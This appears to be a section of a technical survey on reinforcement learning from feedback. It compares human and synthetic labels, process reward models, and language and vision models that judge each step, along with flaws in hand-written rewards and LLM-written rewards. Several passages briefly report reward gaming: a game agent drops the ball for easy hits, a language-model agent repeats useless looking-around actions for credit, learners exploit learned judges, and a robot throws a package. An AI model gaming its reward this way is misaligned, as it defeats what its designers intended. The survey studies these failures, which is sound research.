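Christiano and colleagues ran the first large test of the method, comparing human and synthetic labels on eight simulated robot tasks. The learner had no access to the true reward. It trained on 700 labels from people, or on 350, 700 or 1,400 from a scripted teacher that always picked the clip with more true reward.

With 700 labels, the learner nearly matched one trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it slightly outperformed the one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. If so, it helped that the labels didn't show which steps in a clip earned the reward. For example, if the true step rewards are (0, 0, 3), a model that spreads the 3 over all three steps rewards the learner sooner for heading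 the right way.

People's labels were usually a little less useful than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, they were between half as efficient and equally efficient.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. People's labels did much better than the synthetic ones here because they favoured an upright posture, which the robot needs in order to walk. The instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this was less helpful.

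However, the idea came from the researchers' instructions, so a script following the same rule might have done just as well. The result also comes from a single run with human labels, while each synthetic result is an average of five runs.

The true rewards in these tasks depended on distances, positions and speeds, so they were informative at most steps. The racing game Enduro was closer to a sparse-reward problem, because a learner that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. The game was hard to learn from either its score or synthetic labels. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained with their labels did better than the same algorithm trained on the score.

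This kind of help is unreliable. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, people's labels beat synthetic ones in only one game and did clearly worse in three. In Pong and the brick-breaking game Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Choosing between clips is only one way to judge longer behaviour. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six had walking, running or swimming robots, one had a robot arm and three were driving tasks. They took clips of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training and generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind:

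| Feedback | How the program generated it | How the reward model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of clip returns into ten equal bands and scored each clip from 1 to 10 | Matched its summed reward to the score |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with the higher return and left out close pairs | Ranked the chosen clip higher |
| Demonstration | Let a trained expert act from the clip's starting state | Ranked the expert's clip above random behaviour |
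| Correction | Paired the expert's clip with the original if the expert earned more | Ranked the expert's clip above the original |
| Description | Grouped similar states and actions and gave each group's average reward | Matched its reward for a typical member to that average |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the group with the higher average reward | Ranked that group higher |

Some kinds of error-free feedback brought the learner up to the expert's level in three environments. In others, such as Ant and Swimmer, the learner did much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer.

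Descriptions have the advantage of concerning single steps, so there is no credit to divide within a clip. They also contain more information, because each average summarises the true rewards of every step in its group, while a comparison indicates only which of two clips is better. Metz and colleagues note that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added errors to the feedback. Moderate errors sometimes helped the learner, especially with corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying too much on nearly identical pairs. When feedback was scarce, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less useful. That test may be unfair to descriptions, because the researchers formed the groups from the full dataset and then discarded some.

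A reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour is a poor guide to how well a learner will do with that reward. In Ant, the model closely matched the true reward, but the learner did poorly. In Humanoid, a two-legged walking task, the learner came close to the expert's level even though the match was weak, particularly with demonstrations.

Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The average of the six reward models did as well as the best single kind in one running task, but no better than a typical single kind in a walking task.

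### Starting with bad examples

Before the first label arrives, the reward model's predictions are random, and the expert's early answers may go on showing it that flailing about is bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, save those answers with a method called SDP:

1. A random policy acts for 50,000 steps.
2. The program labels every step with the lowest reward the task can give.
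3. The reward model trains on these labels.
4. The learner trains on the same steps and then practises briefly, so that the expert's first clips show something new.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods that learn from comparisons and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. It also helped when the teacher rated single clips. With as few as 60 ratings, the learner's final performance could be about as good as that of one trained on the true reward.

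Sixteen people then trained agents on two balancing tasks, using 40 comparisons in one and 48 in the other. In both tasks, SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance over PEBBLE, one of the four original methods.

In tests on a walking task with clip ratings, leaving out either the training on bad examples or the practice that follows made the results worse. Using 5,000 random steps also helped less than using 15,000. The bad examples can also come from a related task. Steps from a partly trained policy for standing helped a robot learn to walk about as much as steps from the walking task itself.

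SDP relies on random behaviour being close to worthless, which is nearly always true when the reward is sparse. On the ten-press lock, almost every random press earns 0, the lowest possible reward. The labels would therefore be almost perfectly accurate, but they wouldn't show which failed attempts came closest to opening the lock, so the expert would still have to supply that information.

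## Language and vision models as judges of each step

A reward model trained on random behaviour can recognise failure, but it can't identify which failures came close to success, whereas a person often can. Suppose a household robot has to put a hot potato on the table and runs out of time with the potato in the microwave. It did better than a robot that spent the episode facing a wall, although both get a reward of 0. General language and vision models can often recognise this difference too, and researchers now use them to judge a learner's steps directly.

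A judge may supply knowledge that the task's reward lacks, such as that microwaves heat potatoes, or it may only divide a known outcome among the steps that led to it. The difference matters most when every attempt fails, because there is then no success to divide, but a judge with relevant knowledge can still tell useful steps from useless ones.

### Labels from people and from repeated attempts

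A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, not only its outcome. Researchers first built such models to pick the best of several written solutions to a math problem, using labels supplied by people. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a labeling procedure based on 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues. An annotator looks for the first step with a serious error, meaning the reasoning is wrong or the solution can't succeed unless the step is revised. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

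For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Such labels add knowledge because an annotator can spot a false step that the final answer doesn't reveal. They are expensive because the annotators need to know mathematics.

Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the annotators with repeated attempts. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, so six successes out of eight give 0.75. The alternative is a hard label, which *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) defines as 1 if any continuation succeeds. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes the approach as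 scoring a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer.

These labels record only outcomes, so they are all zero on tasks the model never solves, such as Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graphs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, makes the general point that a learned judge can make a target more detailed without changing its source.

The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. If that model corrects an earlier mistake, the mistaken step gets a high score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) aims to remove this bias. *DuaShepherd* (2025) treats a step's correctness and its potential as separate properties and trains one model to predict both.

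Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that step scores don't require step labels at all. They train a language model to tell good answers from bad ones, using the score

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y is the whole answer, π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each step's score is the part of the sum that the step's tokens contribute. On a set of mathematical problems, this method did better than a strong method in the style of Math-Shepherd while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, as one would expect if those labels only restate information already in the outcomes.

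### Asking a general model

A general language model such as DeepSeek-V3 can label the steps of a solution without repeatedly completing the solution. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* sampled 15 solutions to each problem and had DeepSeek-V3 mark every step as right or wrong.

Such labels are more trustworthy for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions. The researchers labelled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. They also compared the model's labels with those of a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the judge has to decide whether a thought adds anything useful.

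In mathematics, a program can sometimes check whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a proof-checking language, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary prose. Agents that browse websites or move objects rarely have such a checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and that researchers have to estimate this from what happens later. It also warns that a learner can exploit a trained model used as a judge.

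Zhang proves with a small example that a written log may not even show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, a hidden setting of the site determines which one, and the agent always succeeds. The log doesn't show what the other button would have done, so either button could be better on average. Zhang therefore treats a judge's scores as a proxy for credit until someone has checked them against what happens when the agent acts differently or continues from the same point.

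### Comparing choices before and after hindsight

Retrospective in-context learning, or RICL, asks a language model for advice instead of a score. It then measures how much the advice changes the learner's choices. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The learner, which is itself a language model, plays an episode. In each state s it chooses action a with probability π₀(a | s).
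2. For each state in the episode, another language model, the reflector, reads everything that happened from that point on, including any reward. It then writes a short piece of advice for that state.
3. The program adds the advice to the learner's prompt for the same state and reads off the new probabilities, π′(a | s).
4. The program calculates the advantage of each action from the change in its probability, and averages the results over several episodes.

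The formula for the last step is

A(s, a) = β [log (π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + log Z(s)]

The term log Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action comes out best.

Suppose the learner is standing next to a key that it needs for a door further along. It picks up the key with probability 0.2 and moves right with probability 0.5. After an episode in which the learner reached the door without the key, the reflector advises picking up the key first, which changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2. If we leave out the constant and set β to 1, picking up the key gets log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and moving right gets log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so a single failed episode gives a clear signal about this step.

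The researchers then train the learner on these results, a method they call RICOL. It moves the learner only part of the way towards the advised probabilities:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)^(1−α) × π′(a | s)^α

In this example, the two remaining actions, moving left and unlocking the door, have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 before the advice and 0.1 each after it. With α = 0.5, the probability of picking up the key rises from 0.2 to 0.38 instead of 0.6. The smaller change limits the damage from bad advice.

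The theorem supporting RICL is that for any two policies, there is some reward function whose advantages match the change in probabilities. This is weaker support than it seems, because that function need not be the task's own reward. If the reflector advised the learner to walk into a wall, the changed probabilities would match some reward function too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the estimates are right.

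One experiment used a ten-cell corridor with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right, for which the researchers could calculate the true advantages. RICL estimated them from about ten episodes as accurately as averaging the returns did from about 1,000. The returns alone can't account for this difference. The reflector almost certainly started with the knowledge that keys open doors, which had to be learned from the rewards in the averaging method.

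RICL also detected a weakness specific to the learner. The advice changed the learner's choices most at two points, and both peaks matched the true advantages. One was where the learner picks up the key, and the other came earlier, where this learner often failed to head for the key. A language model that read 1,000 episodes and named the critical state in each found only the key. General knowledge is enough to tell that the key matters, but the earlier mistake depends on the learner's own habits, which RICL measures directly.

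The researchers then tried four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and gets a reward only for success. The learner had 3 billion parameters, and the reflector was GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini played the tasks itself, it solved at most 40% of the episodes in any of them. The trained learner did better on all four, so it wasn't merely copying GPT-4o mini.

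It also needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment as a language model of similar size trained with PPO, a standard method that learns a critic from the rewards. After the stage with advice, the researchers continued training on the environment's own rewards, so the final success rates don't come from the advice alone.

To test the effect of bad advice, the researchers replaced RICL's reflector with a scripted teacher that told the learner whether to keep or change each action. In the one task they tried, training remained effective when the teacher was right only 70% of the time. A more serious limitation is that RICL needs the probability of every available action. BabyAI has only six actions, but an agent that writes long passages before acting has too many possible outputs to list, so the researchers suggest sampling some of them.

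### One question per step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DM-PRM, a method that uses a decision model to judge each step directly. A decision model is a general model that outputs a probability, instead of text, as its answer to a yes-or-no question. DM-PRM uses a commercial one, Jev 1.13, without further training. The model receives the task, the first observation and a log of every action and its result. The last line of the log states whether the episode succeeded. For each step, the question is whether the step made progress towards completing the task, and the model's answer is a score p between 0 and 1.

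Fan and colleagues add these scores to existing training methods, starting with GRPO. In GRPO, the learner attempts each task several times (eight in their experiments). Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, which is the attempt's outcome minus the average outcome for that task, divided by the standard deviation of those outcomes. If all eight attempts fail, the outcomes give no signal. In the first round of training, this happened in 9 of 16 tasks on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

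DM-PRM compares each step's score with all the step scores from the eight attempts. With their mean μ and standard deviation σ, the credit c and the new advantage are

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A_new = A + w × c

A step with a score of 0.9, in a group with a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.25, gets a credit of (0.9 − 0.4)/0.25 = 2. If half of the attempts succeeded, GRPO gives each step an advantage of about 1 in the successful attempts and about −1 in the failed ones. With a weight w of 1, the step's total is about 3 in a success and 1 in a failure. Because the total is positive even in a failed attempt, the learner becomes more likely to repeat the step. If all eight attempts failed, the step's total is still 2.

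The minimum of 0.1 in the formula stops tiny differences from counting as large ones. If the scores have a spread of only 0.01, a step 0.02 above the mean gets a credit of 0.2, instead of the 2 it would get without the minimum.

Fan and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 150 rounds. They also added DM-PRM to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already give separate credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same states. The table shows the success rates after training, in per cent:

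| Training method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The judge helps most where the training method has no step-level signal of its own. GiGPO and GraphGPO already have one, and the gains over them are only two to seven points and don't extend to every kind of task. In seen rooms, success on tasks with two objects fell from 81% to 68% when the researchers added DM-PRM to GiGPO, although the runs varied a lot. On WebShop, most of the goals in the standard test also occur in training. On goals the agents had never trained on, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each version.

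Judging took less than 2% of the training time on ALFWorld and cost under $20 per run. On four sets of problems that test whether a judge can locate errors, Claude Sonnet 5 cost between $11 and $27 per thousand problems, while the decision model cost less than $1. The results so far cover two benchmarks and one small learner.

### Why the shopping agent stopped buying

The formula above worked on ALFWorld but backfired on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model rightly gives most purchases a low score. In the first round of training, the average score was 0.08 for buying, 0.18 for selecting an option such as a colour, 0.46 for searching and 0.20 over all steps. If the spread was 0.2, a typical search received a credit of 1.3 and a typical purchase −0.6. The agent therefore learned to search more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying.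 After three rounds of a trial run, the number of purchases in 128 episodes had fallen from 39 to 23.

DM-PRM, like TAMER, never adds up later scores, so a search gets its credit whether or not a good purchase follows, even though it is useful only if one does. A different baseline value would not have fixed this, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the average update unchanged, as in COACH.

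Fan and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average score of steps with the same type of page and action. A typical search and a typical purchase now both get a credit of 0. A purchase that scores 0.3 gets (0.3 − 0.08)/0.2 = 1.1, while a search with the same score gets −0.8. The agent learns from the credit which product to buy and which search to make, and from the outcome whether to buy at all.

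The program compares a click that does nothing with the most common kind of real action on the same page. If it compared such clicks only with each other, a useless click would be about average and go unpunished. The researchers also lowered the weight from 1 to 0.3, because at full weight the agent learned to buy too late.

With these changes, the share of test episodes that ended with the wrong product fell from 26% under GRPO to 13%. But when all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent can no longer learn from the credit that buying is necessary, because the credit for a purchase depends only on how it compares with other purchases.

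Designers can check for this problem before training by testing whether the actions that complete a task score above the average step. On ALFWorld, using a lamp averaged 0.45 and taking an object averaged 0.37, compared with 0.15 across all steps, so a single baseline pushed the agent toward these actions.

### What the judge adds to the outcome

On ALFWorld, the decision model's scores mostly don't repeat the outcome of the episode, even though the log it is given includes that outcome. Fan and colleagues looked at nine groups of eight attempts in which every attempt had failed. Steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit. Over the first 25 rounds of training, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the scores, and the outcome of the episode explained 7%.

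The decision model's scores also depend on the task. In another set of ALFWorld episodes, which mixed expert and random actions, it gave an average score of 0.92 to taking an object named in the task and 0.07 to taking any other object. The task's reward provides no such information until an attempt succeeds.

But some of the knowledge comes from the question. In the ALFWorld version, progress includes opening a place the agent has not yet searched or using the right appliance, and the model is instructed to answer "false" for repeated steps and objects that the task doesn't need. A person wrote this general strategy, and the decision model applies it to each episode. When the researchers reworded the question, success after 60 rounds stayed about the same in seen rooms but fell from 83% to 77% in unseen ones, with one run for each wording. The model still did far better than a simple hand-written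 rule used in its place.

On WebShop, the scores depend more on the outcome. The question given to the decision model includes the rule that if the episode ended in success, the product the agent bought was the right one to open. In one pair of attempts at the same task, opening the product and buying it each scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. The judge mostly traces a known result back to the decisions behind it, which is useful for credit assignment but adds less of the model's own knowledge than on ALFWorld. Withholding the last line of the log would directly measure how much knowledge the model adds.

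### The furthest phase and when it began

Judging every step is harder when the evidence is video, because a model would have to look at many images. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model one question about each recorded episode. Their five simulated tasks, which include picking up a needle and pulling gauze, give a reward only for finishing.

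A designer first lists the visible phases of the task in order. For the needle, they are approaching it, grasping it, lifting it and holding it steadily. The rest of the procedure is automatic:

1. A program turns the episode into seven pictures, six of them in time order and one showing what moved between the start and the end.
2. The vision-language model, GPT-5.4, names the furthest phase the robot reached, the interval in which it first got there and its own confidence.
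3. The program discards episodes without progress and answers with a confidence below 0.7.
4. It gives the episode a total credit according to its phase, such as 0.20 for a grasp, 0.55 for a lift and 0.90 for success.
5. It divides this credit equally among the steps within ten of the estimated arrival.

Suppose the robot lifts the needle between steps 38 and 42, then drops it. The task's own reward is 0. The program treats step 40 as the arrival and divides 0.55 equally among the 21 steps from 30 to 50, or about 0.026 each. Later steps, including the drop if it comes after step 50, get nothing.

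The learner trains on a mixture of these recordings and its own new experience, which keeps the task's sparse reward. It samples steps near the arrival more often. It also copies the recorded actions there, unless it estimates that its own action has a higher value.

The average success rate over the five tasks was 12.3% with the sparse reward alone, 75.2% with the model's feedback, and 88.6% with perfect phase labels from the simulator. The gap of about 13 points between the last two reflects the model's mistakes. Depending on the task, the model named exactly the right phase in 33% to 58% of the episodes and was within one phase in 73% to 91%. Its estimate of the arrival time was off by 8 to 25 steps on average, so the credit often missed some of the steps it should have covered.

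In a separate experiment, Liuchen and colleagues changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.4 judged the same pictures of the same episodes, but gave either a single score for the whole attempt or the phase and arrival. Average success was 76.8% with the score and 84.2% with the phase and arrival. A score measures how good an attempt was, but doesn't identify what was good about it or when it happened. The gain was 20 points for inserting a tube called a shunt, but only three to five for the other four tasks.

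The model contributes to this system by recognising from pictures that the needle has left the table, information that the reward for finishing does not provide. The designers set the order of the phases and the credit for each.

Results also depend heavily on the recordings, because the model can't credit a lift that never happened. In another experiment, success averaged 84.8% when the recordings came from a policy trained on a detailed hand-written reward, which used information from inside the simulator. It averaged 73.3% with recordings from a policy trained on the sparse reward and 33.7% with recordings of random movements. The best result therefore depended partly on a hand-written reward, even though the learner never received that reward.

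Tests on the needle task measured how much the feedback adds to these recordings. With episodes from the policy trained on the hand-written reward, copying every recorded action equally gave 30% success, and favouring episodes that reached later phases gave 50%. Further training on the task's own reward raised success to 63%, and adding the credit around each arrival and sampling those steps more often raised it to 87%.

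The feedback also worked on a real robot that had to pick up a block. All versions used the same recordings and only 100 further steps of experience. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with feedback on the phase and arrival, in 11 when the model scored each frame, and in 6 when the program spread the credit evenly over the whole episode.

### Smaller gains for coding agents

Software repair can't be divided into a few visible phases, and a mistake may cause damage dozens of steps later. *FLARE* (2026) trains a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to rate each step as safe, slightly harmful or critical. If something went wrong, the model also identifies the type of error, such as skipping a necessary test.

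To produce training labels for the small judge, a larger system examined failed attempts together with the correct repair and the tests that the agent's version had failed. It traced each failure to the earliest step that caused it, then rewrote its explanation using only what had been visible at that step. The small judge learned from the rewritten explanations, so it can work without the correct repair. Reviewers checked 608 of the labels and found the wrong severity in 6% of them. Three labels still revealed details of the correct repair.

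FLARE turns the judgements into step rewards, based partly on how often attempts succeeded after steps of that kind. It then averages these rewards over the attempt and adds the result to the reward for passing the tests. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. If one step in a fifty-step attempt gets a reward of −1 and the rest get 0, the attempt's reward falls by 0.02, which lowers the advantage for all fifty steps.

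With the judge's feedback, attempts with the same outcome can get different rewards, so the learner has something to learn from even when all of them fail. But training doesn't use the judge's information about which step went wrong to reward steps individually. Training with the judge raised the average pass rate on four sets of software tasks to 41.24%, compared with 37.77% for the same training on test results alone.

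The gains ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 points, much smaller than DM-PRM's gains over GRPO. Averaging away the step-level information may partly explain this, but the tasks are also harder and the learners differ. The judge can point out a mistake without giving the agent the skill to fix it. All four results were gains, but the comparison includes no margins of error, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

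## What expert feedback adds over hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues had to write a question for their judge, and Liuchen and colleagues had to list the phases of each surgical task. A designer who knows that much could write a reward formula instead, which costs almost nothing to run. The argument for using an expert anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee every state the learner will reach.
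2. A fixed rule scores the form of an action, not its purpose.
3. An expert sees the context in which the learner acts.
4. Expert feedback therefore guides the learner better than a hand-written reward.

### What designers fail to foresee

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early statement of the first premise. A designer makes sure that the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the learner later meets others, such as a new type of terrain. The scenarios that cause trouble may also look harmless. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, which exposed a flaw in the driving reward.

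Designers also make mistakes about states they have considered. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

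A reward counted as valid if the best policy under it achieved the highest possible score. The share of participants' rewards that were valid fell from 83% when the food and water were in neighbouring corners to 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has about a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and it loses a point on every step it is both hungry and thirsty. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

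This participant had considered every state the reward could distinguish, but not how the rewards would add up. Most participants (83%) also rated how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. An expert's scores can fail for the same reason, since people's feedback often creates positive circuits, which are loops an agent can repeat to keep gaining reward. But an expert who is still watching can stop praising an agent that never leaves the water.

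Designers usually find such flaws by trial and error, which can produce a reward that suits only one learner. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the grid world by how well an agent learned with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they compared two other algorithms, the same reward led to a total score of 232,055 with the first and 107 with the second. Expert scores used as extra reward might be just as sensitive to the learner's algorithm and settings.

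Hand-written rewards for automated driving can have serious flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and compared how some of the papers' rewards scored a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher total.

To see how this happens, suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns 0. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

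A larger crash penalty, however, can make never moving the best choice for a learner that still crashes all the time. If the reward is 1 point per metre and one crash every 100,000 kilometres is acceptable, the penalty needs to be about 100 million points. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. This may explain why the review found no spectacular failures in the trained cars, since designers would have noticed those and adjusted the reward. But designers can correct only the failures that appear in their tests.

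### Rewarding the form of an action

One of the driving rewards penalised every lane change. That discourages pointless weaving, but also moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 19 papers, 13 similarly rewarded a particular driving style, such as staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight.

Fan and colleagues tested the second premise more directly by replacing their decision model with a rule. The rule gave a step 0 if nothing happened, if the agent's output wasn't a valid action, or if the step repeated an earlier one with the same result. Every other step got 1. The program then standardised these scores and gave them the same weight as the model's. The table shows success rates on the household tasks in ALFWorld after 60 rounds of training, in per cent, with one run each:

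| Source of step credit | Validation | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 32.0 | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Rule | 11.7 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Decision model | 71.1 | 72.1 | 82.9 |

The untrained agent succeeded in 7.6% of episodes in seen rooms and 4.8% in unseen ones, so training with the rule achieved almost nothing.

At first, the rule reduced actions without effect faster than the decision model did, within eight updates, and the agent's success rate had risen after ten rounds. But the agent also spent a growing share of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects. These actions produce a new description, so the rule gives them full credit, but they don't bring the potato any closer to the table. The decision model scored them near zero, and when the agent was trained with those scores, they fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

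The result is evidence against this particular rule, which contained very little knowledge. It gave the same credit for picking up any object, needed or not, and included none of the advice in the decision model's question. A designer could put some of this advice into code, because objects and places in ALFWorld have names. One more line of code would stop the agent from earning credit by looking around, although the agent might then find another useless action to repeat. A smaller weight might also have limited the damage.

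The second premise therefore holds for simple rules. A detailed rule can take an action's purpose into account, but only in the cases somebody has written down. Writing down the cases may be feasible for a household with six types of task, but a shopping site with thousands of products and instructions would need far more of them.

### What the expert can see

On ALFWorld the third premise is easy to satisfy, because the judge reads a log of every action and its result. A judge that watches video may miss something important. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched clips of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on tasks with a humanoid robot.

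In one care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It did well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Such a force is hard to judge from a video, but the simulator calculates it at every step, so a hand-written reward can penalise it in a single line.

The researchers' vision-language judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people reviewed the clips and corrected the view. A model may capture the task much better than a formula does, but it can use only the evidence the designer gives it. If speed or force matters, the judge needs those measurements as well as the images.

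### The circularity objection

Much of the evidence for simulated experts comes from scripted teachers that compute their labels from a dense hand-written reward. These experiments cannot show that feedback replaces such a reward, because the teacher needs one to produce the labels. The labels contain no knowledge of the task that the reward lacks, and they reproduce the reward's mistakes. With the driving reward above, the teacher would prefer the car that crashed to the one that stayed parked.

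The objection applies to Christiano and colleagues' synthetic labels and to all four tasks in the B-Pref benchmark. It also applies to *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The paper's method helps a designer improve a reward, but its experiments replaced the designer with a program that already had the true reward.

Researchers can reply that these experiments measure how many labels a method needs and how well it copes with wrong ones. The learner never sees the dense reward, but without it researchers could not easily check whether 700 labels had been enough. Labels can also be easier to learn from than the reward used to generate them, as some of Christiano and colleagues' synthetic labels were.

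This is a good defence of using scripted teachers for testing. But the number of labels applies to human teachers only if people answer as the script does, and they did not with the four-legged Ant robot.

A simulated expert can add something to a hand-written reward if its knowledge comes from somewhere other than a dense reward. GUIDE's simulator learned from a person, and a general language model draws on its own training, although a person still has to write the prompt. The script for the ten-press lock needs only the combination, but someone must already have solved the task to provide it.

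Using a trained policy as the expert avoids the need for a hand-written dense reward only if the policy learned without one. Xu's LunarLander player was trained on a dense reward, so it doesn't qualify. The best recordings for the surgical robot also came from a policy trained on a hand-written reward, so that result only partly avoids the need for one.

Even a simulated expert without access to the answer has to outperform a good hand-written reward. The combined vote of Ji and Chen's fifty simulators did this in both mazes, which is stronger evidence for feedback than any number of labels from a script that has access to the answer.

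### When a language model writes the reward

A language model can also write a reward formula instead of judging the learner's steps. The formula is then as fixed as a hand-written one during training, but the knowledge in it comes from the model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the best-known method of this kind:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
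2. A separate learner trains on each program.
3. A hand-written measure of success picks the best result.
4. GPT-4 reads how each part of the winning reward changed during training and writes 16 revised programs.

The researchers ran Eureka's five-round search five times for each task, using up to 400 training runs. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83%. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

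The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks and had not necessarily gone through a comparable search, but they had the advantage of training settings tuned to make them work. The large search clearly mattered. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than a single round of 32, and the score fell by 28.6% on one set of tasks when GPT-4 was no longer shown how the parts of the reward had changed.

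Human knowledge still helped. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward, the result was better than both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the grid-world study, whose participants ranked the states sensibly but got the totals wrong.

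Eureka does not need a dense human-written reward, but it still needs a measure of success and searches for whatever scores highest on it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. Eureka's reward taught the robot to throw the package. The throw counted as a success, and Eureka could not detect the problem because it never examined the robot's behaviour.

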